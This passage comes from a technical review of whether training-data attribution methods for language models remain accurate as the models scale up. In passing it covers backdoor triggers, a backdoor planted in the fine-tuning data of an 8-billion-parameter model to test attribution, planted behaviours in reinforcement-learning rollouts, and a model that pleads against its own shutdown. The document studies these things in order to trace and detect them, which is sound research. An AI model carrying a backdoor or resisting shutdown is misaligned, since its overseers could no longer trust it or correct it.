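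The rule for backdoors may not hold for ordinary facts. A trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the corpus, so adding clean text adds no competing examples of what should follow it. But a larger corpus contains more statements about a real town or company, and these compete with any one fact about it. The Hubble result suggests that a constant number of examples won't always have a constant effect.

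### Data that suits one size and not another

Dang, Just and Jia (2026), in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning*, report a case where the same change in data moved small and large models in opposite directions. In the earlier examples, the direction was the same even if the sizes of the effects differed. They fine-tuned five models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on answers to mathematics problems, written by two larger models. For each model they built two training sets. For each problem, one set contained the answer that the model gave the highest probability before fine-tuning, and the other contained the answer it gave the lowest. They evaluated the fine-tuned models on ten mathematics and science tests.

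The table gives the average difference in accuracy over the ten tests, computed from the published scores. A positive number means training on the improbable answers worked better.

| Model size | After one pass through the data | After five passes | Tests on which improbable answers won, after five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | −8.5 points | −7.8 points | 0 of 10 |
| 3 billion | −10.9 | −6.6 | 0 of 10 |
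| 4 billion | −9.1 | −2.5 | 3 of 10 |
| 7 billion | −7.6 | +1.0 | 6 of 10 |
| 8 billion | −4.0 | +1.5 | 9 of 10 |

After one pass, every model did better when trained on answers it already found probable. After five passes, this was still true of the smaller models, but the two largest did slightly better with improbable answers. Dang and colleagues explain that improbable answers contain more that is new to the model, and that a small model can't absorb it. In one of their examples, the model with 1.5 billion parameters repeats the question and then gets stuck repeating a wrong number, the one with 3 billion repeats an intermediate step, and the one with 7 billion finishes the solution.

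If the pattern is real, a developer who chose fine-tuning data by testing a small proxy, or by testing the large model for too short a time, would choose the wrong set for the large model. A proxy experiment would have to match the length of training as well as the data.

The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence that small models prefer probable answers. The advantage for the two largest models is 1 to 1.5 points. Each score is also the best of 20 checkpoints, chosen on the test itself, which favours whichever training run fluctuates more. Some of the tests are tiny, and on one of them a single question is worth 3.3 points.

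The models differ in more than size. The 7-billion-parameter model is a version specialised in mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter one had already been trained to follow instructions, and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter ones belong to a newer generation. Better prior training in mathematics could produce the same pattern even if size had no effect.

This result is also hard to read as a response to a change in data, because each student selected its own probable and improbable answers, so any two students may have trained on different sets. All five students are Qwen models, while one Qwen model and one Gemma model wrote the answers. The improbable answers may therefore be mostly Gemma's, and the experiment may partly measure which teacher suits which student. Training models of the same generation on one fixed pair of sets, with several seeds each, would separate these explanations.

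### Which documents matter at each size

Two models can show the same total response to a corpus and still depend on different documents in it. Grosse and colleagues compared influence scores in models of four sizes, from 810 million to 52 billion parameters, and found that the highest-ranked sequences became more abstract as the models grew. For the shutdown dialogue, for example, the top sequences went from text that shared stray words with it to the story about Hal. Training text in one language also influenced queries in another language more in the larger models.

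Retraining has not confirmed these scores, and if EK-FAC is more accurate at some model sizes than at others, that could explain part of the trend. But the trend is plausible, and it fits the arithmetic experiment, in which the smallest model learned nothing usable from problems that taught the larger ones a skill.

If an 810-million-parameter model responds to the words in a dialogue while a 52-billion-parameter model responds to the situation, the smaller model could be a misleading proxy. An investigator might suspect that science fiction taught the larger model to plead against its own shutdown. Retraining the smaller model without such stories might change nothing, even if the stories did influence the larger model.

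The proxy experiments on pretraining data don't settle whether small models respond to data changes as much larger ones do. The reference model of Khaddaj and colleagues has 760 million parameters, fewer than the smallest model in which Grosse and colleagues looked for abstract influence. The close agreement between small and large language models was therefore found only at sizes where the top-ranked documents may still match a query mainly because they share its words.

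## Whether a method's accuracy on small models carries over to frontier models

An attribution method could predict the effects of data well on a small model and badly on a large one, even if both models respond to data in the same way. Anyone who wants to rely on small-scale tests therefore has to keep three claims apart:

- Shared response: adding or removing the same text changes small and large models alike.
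- Stable accuracy: a method predicts those changes as well for a large model as for a small one.
- Stable ranking: a method that beats another on small models also beats it on large ones.

A method can be accurate on a small model but not on a large one, even if removing the same data affects both models equally. Suppose that removing website A, B or C from the training data raises the loss on a query by 0.3, 0.2 or 0.1, in both models. The method might score the websites 3, 2 and 1 from the small model's gradients but 1, 3 and 2 from the large model's, because it had to compress much longer gradients.

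A method could also be equally accurate on small and large models that respond differently to their training data. For the shutdown dialogue, Grosse and colleagues' top-ranked text changed from stray word matches at 810 million parameters to the Hal story at 52 billion. Their method could be equally accurate at both sizes if the two models did learn from different text. Model size could also change which of two methods is more accurate. If one method's LDS falls from 0.4 to 0.2 with size and another's from 0.3 to 0.25, the second overtakes the first.

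The experiments of Khaddaj and colleagues mostly concern shared response. Their LDS test on image classifiers supports scoring the data with a small model and applying the scores to the large one as a workaround. The test doesn't measure how accurate TRAK is at each width, because it used retrained copies of only the widest network.

### The size of the gap

The reference language model of Khaddaj and colleagues has 760 million parameters and was trained on 15.3 billion tokens (the paper also gives 15.9 billion). At six operations per parameter per token, the lower count gives 7 × 10¹⁹ training operations, which matches the paper's figure. The largest published estimate for a frontier model in 2025 was about 5 × 10²⁶, or seven million times as many. Developers of newer models rarely publish their training compute, which is probably higher.

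Some models whose size and token count are public fall between these two, including Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1. According to *MAI-Thinking-1*, a summary of the company's technical report, the model has a trillion parameters, uses 35 billion of them for each token, and was pretrained on 30 trillion tokens.

| Model | Parameters in use | Training tokens | Operations | Relative to the 760-million model |
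|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest proxy | 37 million | 0.84 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁷ | 1/370 |
| Reference model | 760 million | 15.3 billion | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1 |
| Model trained twice on C4 | 8 billion | 320 billion | 1.5 × 10²² | 220 |
| OLMo 3 | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 17,000 |
| MAI-Thinking-1 | 35 billion | 30 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 90,000 |
| Largest 2025 estimate | not published | not published | 5 × 10²⁶ | 7 million |

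On a log scale, the proxy experiments cover little more than a quarter of the distance from the smallest proxy to the frontier estimate. At the largest scale tested, agreement had already weakened on two of the six test sets.

### Smaller effects and more substitutes

A larger corpus could make attribution more accurate, because each document changes the model less and a linear approximation of its effect is closer. But other errors in the scores may not shrink with the effect, which could offset this gain.

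Matlin et al. (2026) used TrackStar to find which parts of the pretraining corpus support social reasoning and which support science reasoning in OLMo3-7B, an open-recipe model with 7 billion parameters. They judged the scores of single documents too noisy, so they sorted the documents into 576 bins, one for each combination of 24 formats and 24 topics, and added up the influence within each bin.

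If the random error in one document's score is ten times the true difference between two bins, averaging over 10,000 documents per bin cuts the error to a tenth of the difference. But averaging does not remove systematic error. If the method scores long documents too high, for instance, it will also score the formats that contain them too high. Nobody has published a measurement of how a method's accuracy changes as the pretraining corpus grows and the model stays the same.

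A larger corpus also holds more text that can substitute for any given document. Yu and colleagues found that most gradient methods recalled a smaller share of a fact's sources when it had more of them, but they used one fine-tuned model of 4 billion parameters, so their experiment can't show whether the problem grows with model size. Sindlinger and colleagues cite studies in which researchers filtered every instance of a grammatical construction out of a corpus and the model still learned it from related constructions. Removing exact duplicates, as the developers of OLMo 3 did, leaves these substitutes in the corpus.

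Very small corpora contain too little to attribute. Sindlinger and colleagues took 7,731 facts from a benchmark and counted how often the two names in each fact occurred together in their corpus of 5.6 billion tokens. Only 601 pairs occurred together more than ten times, and the model they trained got 3.6% of the facts right. They had to train another model on Wikipedia to have enough facts to test. A method's score on a model this small depends on an unusual set of facts, those common enough for the model to learn.

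### Compressed gradients

A gradient has as many entries as the model has parameters, so methods that store one gradient per document must compress it. TrackStar reduces each gradient to 65,536 numbers. Chang and colleagues tried several lengths and found that results levelled off around this one for their models of 154 million and 1 billion parameters. Results for their 8-billion-parameter model were still improving at this length, but they had to stop there because the stored gradients for C4 already filled 87 terabytes. A corpus of 30 trillion tokens would need about 16,000 terabytes at the same length.

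Random projection explains part of the pattern. Compressing two vectors to d numbers changes their cosine similarity by a random amount of at least about 1/√d, whatever their original length. With 65,536 numbers, that is 0.004. Among 365 million unrelated passages, the highest similarity would be about 0.023 by chance alone, and that passage would outrank an influential one whose true similarity is lower. With 68 billion passages, the highest would be only 0.026, so the number of documents matters little. The result for the 8-billion-parameter model would make sense if true similarities are smaller in larger models, perhaps because what they learn is spread over more directions, but Chang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

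*LoRIF* has the best measurements of compression. It compares LoGRA, which stores a shortened version of each gradient, with its own method, which shortens each gradient less and then stores the result as the product of two short lists.

| Model | Method | Shortened gradient, as a share of the original | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small, 124 million parameters | LoGRA | 1/1,024 | LDS 0.14 |
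| Same | LoGRA | 1/256 | LDS 0.21 |
| Same | LoGRA | 1/64 | LDS 0.31 |
| Same | EK-FAC | not shortened | LDS 0.39 |
| OLMo-3-7B | LoGRA | 1/16,384 | Tail-patch 0.55% |
| Same | LoRIF | 1/256 | Tail-patch 0.99% |
| Apertus-70B | LoGRA | 1/262,144 | Tail-patch 0.18% |
| Same | LoRIF | 1/4,096 | Tail-patch 0.39% |

On GPT2-small, accuracy more than doubled when the gradient was 16 times longer. On the two large models, LoGRA had to compress the gradients much more to fit them in under 2 terabytes, and compressing them less roughly doubled the tail-patch score. A published LDS for a method on GPT-2 therefore measures a version that would need too much storage to run on a frontier model. The tail-patch scores don't measure how much accuracy falls between 7 and 70 billion parameters, because the two models and their training data differ.

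EK-FAC avoids the loss by recomputing the training gradients for each batch of queries. For 487 queries on GPT2-small, this took 20 hours, while LoGRA took 3.5 minutes with its longest gradients.

### One pass through the data

Developers of frontier models usually train on most of their text only once or a few times. Small experiments often repeat the data much more, up to 200 times in the fine-tuning runs of Yu and colleagues. A single pass should help methods that rely on gradients, because the gradients for a piece of text become small when it is repeated. It also means that a method that follows the training run has only one step per document to account for. But a document that the model saw once at the start may have left hardly any trace by the end, and an influence function computed from the final parameters can't detect this. No published experiment varies the number of passes in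 pretraining and measures how a method's accuracy changes.

Computing one gradient for every passage takes about as much compute as training on the corpus once. For a model trained in a single pass, scoring the whole corpus therefore takes about as much compute as training did, so investigators score a sample instead. Sindlinger and colleagues scored 5 million sentences from each corpus and, for their fact queries, added the sentences they knew to be relevant. An investigator who doesn't know the relevant text can't do that. If 50 of the 68 billion passages in a frontier corpus caused a behaviour, a random sample of 5 million passages would have a 0.4% chance of containing any of them.

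### Mixture-of-experts layers

In a mixture-of-experts model such as MAI-Thinking-1, a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (Yoon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the routes that trained routers chose with alternatives that used equal compute. The routers chose well on tokens that the model predicted with confidence, but missed better routes on the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning. The paper traces this to the training loss, which scores only the route that the token took.

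Mixture-of-experts routing should make attribution harder. A document's gradient covers only the experts that its tokens were routed to. If the document's absence would have sent later text to a different expert, the model would have changed abruptly, which a formula built on small, smooth changes can't predict. But specialised experts might also make attribution easier, since unrelated documents would share fewer parameters and their gradients would overlap less. No one seems to have published an accuracy test of any attribution method on a mixture-of-experts model. OLMoE-1B-7B, one of the four models that Yoon and colleagues examined, would suit such a test because the Allen Institute for AI published its data and code.

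### Reinforcement learning after pretraining

After pretraining, frontier developers train the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that earn a high reward. The model thus generates its own training data, and each attempt is called a rollout. Removing one rollout slightly changes the model, which then generates different rollouts, so there is no fixed corpus to remove a document from.

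*Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) tested attribution in this setting on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using three seeds and a planted behaviour whose cause was known. A control that ranked training steps by gradient size, ignoring the behaviour, did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance. On two of the three seeds, it matched or beat the best method that did target the behaviour. Late in training, when the model showed the behaviour almost every time, the fluency of the text predicted which rollouts contained it at least as well as any gradient method. One signal held up on all three seeds. It came from comparing the gradient of the trigger tokens with a target built from places where the behaviour occurred.

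*Learning from the Right Rollouts* (2026) instead uses attribution to filter out rollouts that reach a right answer through spurious reasoning, and describes attribution for this phase of training as a critical gap. Nautiyal's experiment used a single model size, so it can't show whether accuracy changes with scale. It suggests that any comparison across sizes should include the gradient-size control, since without it a method could seem to improve with scale only because gradient size had become more predictive.

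### The largest models on which each test has run

Several teams have worked with models of 7 billion parameters or more, but few retrained anything. The table lists the largest language model found for each test.

| Test | Largest model | Training data under test | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining with many seeds | GPT2-small, 124 million parameters | 1,024 sequences of Wikipedia text | *LoRIF* |
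| LDS, retraining with several seeds | GPT-2, about 120 million | Fine-tuning text | Vary and colleagues |
| LDS, retraining with the original seed | Gemma-2B | Fine-tuning instructions | Ilyas and Engstrom |
| Repeating training with one document left out of one step | Llama, 1 billion | Fine-tuning instructions | Deng and colleagues |
| Removing top-ranked text from pretraining | Pythia, 160 million | Part or all of the corpus | Chen, Luo and Pan; Coalson and colleagues |
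| Removing top-ranked fine-tuning examples | Qwen3-8B | Examples that include a planted backdoor | *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) |
| Withholding all pretraining text with a known property | GPT-2 medium, about 350 million | Up to 5.6 billion tokens | Sindlinger and colleagues |
| Fact tracing and tail-patch scores, pretraining data | 8 billion | 160 billion tokens | Chang and colleagues |
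| Tail-patch scores, fine-tuning data | Apertus-70B | Up to 3.8 million examples | *LoRIF* |
| Planted behaviour in reinforcement learning | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rollouts | Nautiyal |

The largest model on which anyone has checked a pretraining data attribution method by removing whole documents and retraining has 160 million parameters, a fifth of the size of Khaddaj and colleagues' reference model. Hubble planted documents in the training data of models with up to 8 billion parameters but did not test an attribution method on them. Heidari and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter model on random subsets, but only to fit scores for groups of fine-tuning data.

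Frontier laboratories have published scores without this kind of check. Anthropic's 2023 work on the 52-billion-parameter model included no retraining test at that size. Sindlinger and colleagues report that Ruis and colleagues applied EK-FAC to models of 7 and 35 billion parameters in 2025 and found documents supporting a fact among the top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases. As with other fact-tracing results, the models may have learned the facts from other documents. No frontier laboratory appears to have published a retraining test of attribution on one of its own large models in 2026.

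### The case for transfer and the case against

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that proxies far smaller than a model can stand in for it, up to some limit. Chang and colleagues address accuracy more directly. They found that TrackStar's rankings agreed better with the sentences that state a fact as their models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and as each model trained longer. They infer that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact, and suggest that attribution may match human intuition better for newer generations of models. Chen, Luo and Pan report that the top-ranked text for their OLMo 2 models still showed clear linguistic patterns, though reading that text can't distinguish influence from resemblance.

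Chang and colleagues' trend is the best evidence that attribution might improve with scale, but it measures TrackStar's agreement with fact-stating text, not its accuracy. That agreement would rise if larger models learned more from such text, even if TrackStar were no more accurate. The models also answered different shares of the full set of questions correctly (16%, 28% and 32%).

Chang and colleagues found that TRAK's MRR collapsed when the number of candidate sentences per question grew from about 300 to 19.6 million. They conclude that methods that do well in small settings may be susceptible to noise in larger ones. The model stayed the same in this comparison, but the result is still evidence against transfer because a frontier corpus has far more candidates.

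Sindlinger and colleagues object that earlier work on pretraining data assumed that influence functions work as intended. In their controlled test, the share and kind of relevant text among the top-ranked examples varied with model size. A post on the Alignment Forum, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, reports that removing the fine-tuning data blamed for broad behaviours often did worse than removing data at random, regardless of the method or the amount removed. One method had a language model read each document, so errors in compressed gradients can't explain its failure. The sources of a broad behaviour may instead be too scattered for any ranking to isolate, which would limit removal at every model size.

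Results at a single size can also be too unstable to reveal a trend. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* planted a backdoor in the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and measured how well each method ranked the planted examples. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scored 0.105. Comparing gradients scored 0.095 when the measured quantity was the loss on the whole response, and 0.296 when it was the margin between the right answer and the alternatives. Comparing internal representations scored 0.258 on average, with a spread of 0.235 over three training seeds. With a spread that large, a difference of 0.1 between two model sizes could not be distinguished from variation between seeds.

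The evidence gives no good reason to expect a method with an LDS of 0.4 on GPT-2 to score near 0.4 on a frontier model.

### A study that would decide

One set of training runs could test all three claims, using a single open recipe, such as DataComp-LM, at five sizes. Each size would have four times the parameters and training tokens of the one before, and so use 16 times the compute. Compute would grow about 65,000-fold from the smallest size to the largest, compared with 370-fold in the proxy experiments.

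1. Sort the websites in the corpus into 10,000 groups. Give each model size a corpus of 20 tokens per parameter, and draw the same share of it from each group.
2. Pick 100 random halves of the groups, and use the same halves at every size. Train two models with different seeds on each half.
3. At each size, train two models on the full corpus and compute scores with several methods, including BM25 and ranking by gradient size.
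4. Measure the loss of every model on one fixed set of queries, and compute each method's LDS with the correction for retraining noise.
5. After the fourth size, publish a forecast of every method's LDS at the fifth. Only then train the largest models.

Drawing whole groups instead of single passages keeps the compute manageable, because with random passages, retraining noise could hide the differences between subsets at the larger sizes. However, the test then checks the summed scores of groups, which gives little evidence about the scores of single documents. To test the top of the ranking as well, the experimenters could add 100 small groups, each holding 64 copies of one invented biography. Each biography would be missing from about half of the runs, so the effect of including it could be compared with the summed scores of its copies without extra training runs.

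The prices below use the same assumptions as the earlier estimates, which may be too low by a factor of nearly three.

| Parameters | Tokens in the full corpus | GPU-hours for 200 runs on half the corpus | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 million | 0.5 billion | 5 | $10 |
| 100 million | 2 billion | 83 | $170 |
| 400 million | 8 billion | 1,300 | $2,700 |
| 1.6 billion | 32 billion | 21,000 | $43,000 |
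| 6.4 billion | 128 billion | 340,000 | $680,000 |

The first four sizes would take about 23,000 GPU-hours, compared with about 5,700 for the retraining checks in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar. The fifth size would need a large grant or a company's resources.

Every model size uses the same 100 halves of the training data, so correlating the losses of small and large models across those halves shows how similarly they respond to changes in the data. Comparing the corrected LDS across sizes shows whether each method's accuracy holds, and comparing the order of the methods shows whether their ranking does. Each method's scores would be computed twice to isolate the effect of compression, once with the same number of stored values per passage at every size and once with the same fraction of the gradient. If accuracy fell with size only in the first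 version, compression would be the cause. Repeating the 400-million-parameter stage with a mixture-of-experts model that uses the same number of parameters per token would add about $2,700 to the cost.

The forecast matters because anyone can fit a smooth curve to five points after seeing them. Suppose the first four model sizes gave these invented scores, and the experimenters extended a straight line through them by one step to predict the fifth.

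| Method | 25 million | 100 million | 400 million | 1.6 billion | Forecast for 6.4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.36 |

Method A scores higher than B at every size tested so far, but the forecast puts B ahead at the next size. If A then scored about 0.33 and B about 0.36, the small-scale results would have correctly predicted a reversal that no single small test could show. If A scored 0.15 and B 0.36, something would have changed between 1.6 and 6.4 billion parameters, and extrapolating to still larger models would be unsafe.

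Even the largest of these models would use 1/100,000 of the compute in the frontier estimate, a gap of four more steps of the same size. Without retraining anything, a frontier laboratory could test whether the method's accuracy carries over that gap. It could write invented biographies, include a random half of them in a pretraining run it had already planned, and record beforehand how strongly it expects the method's scores to track the measured effects. Comparing the included and withheld people would then test that prediction on a frontier model, at least for facts with a few dozen sources.
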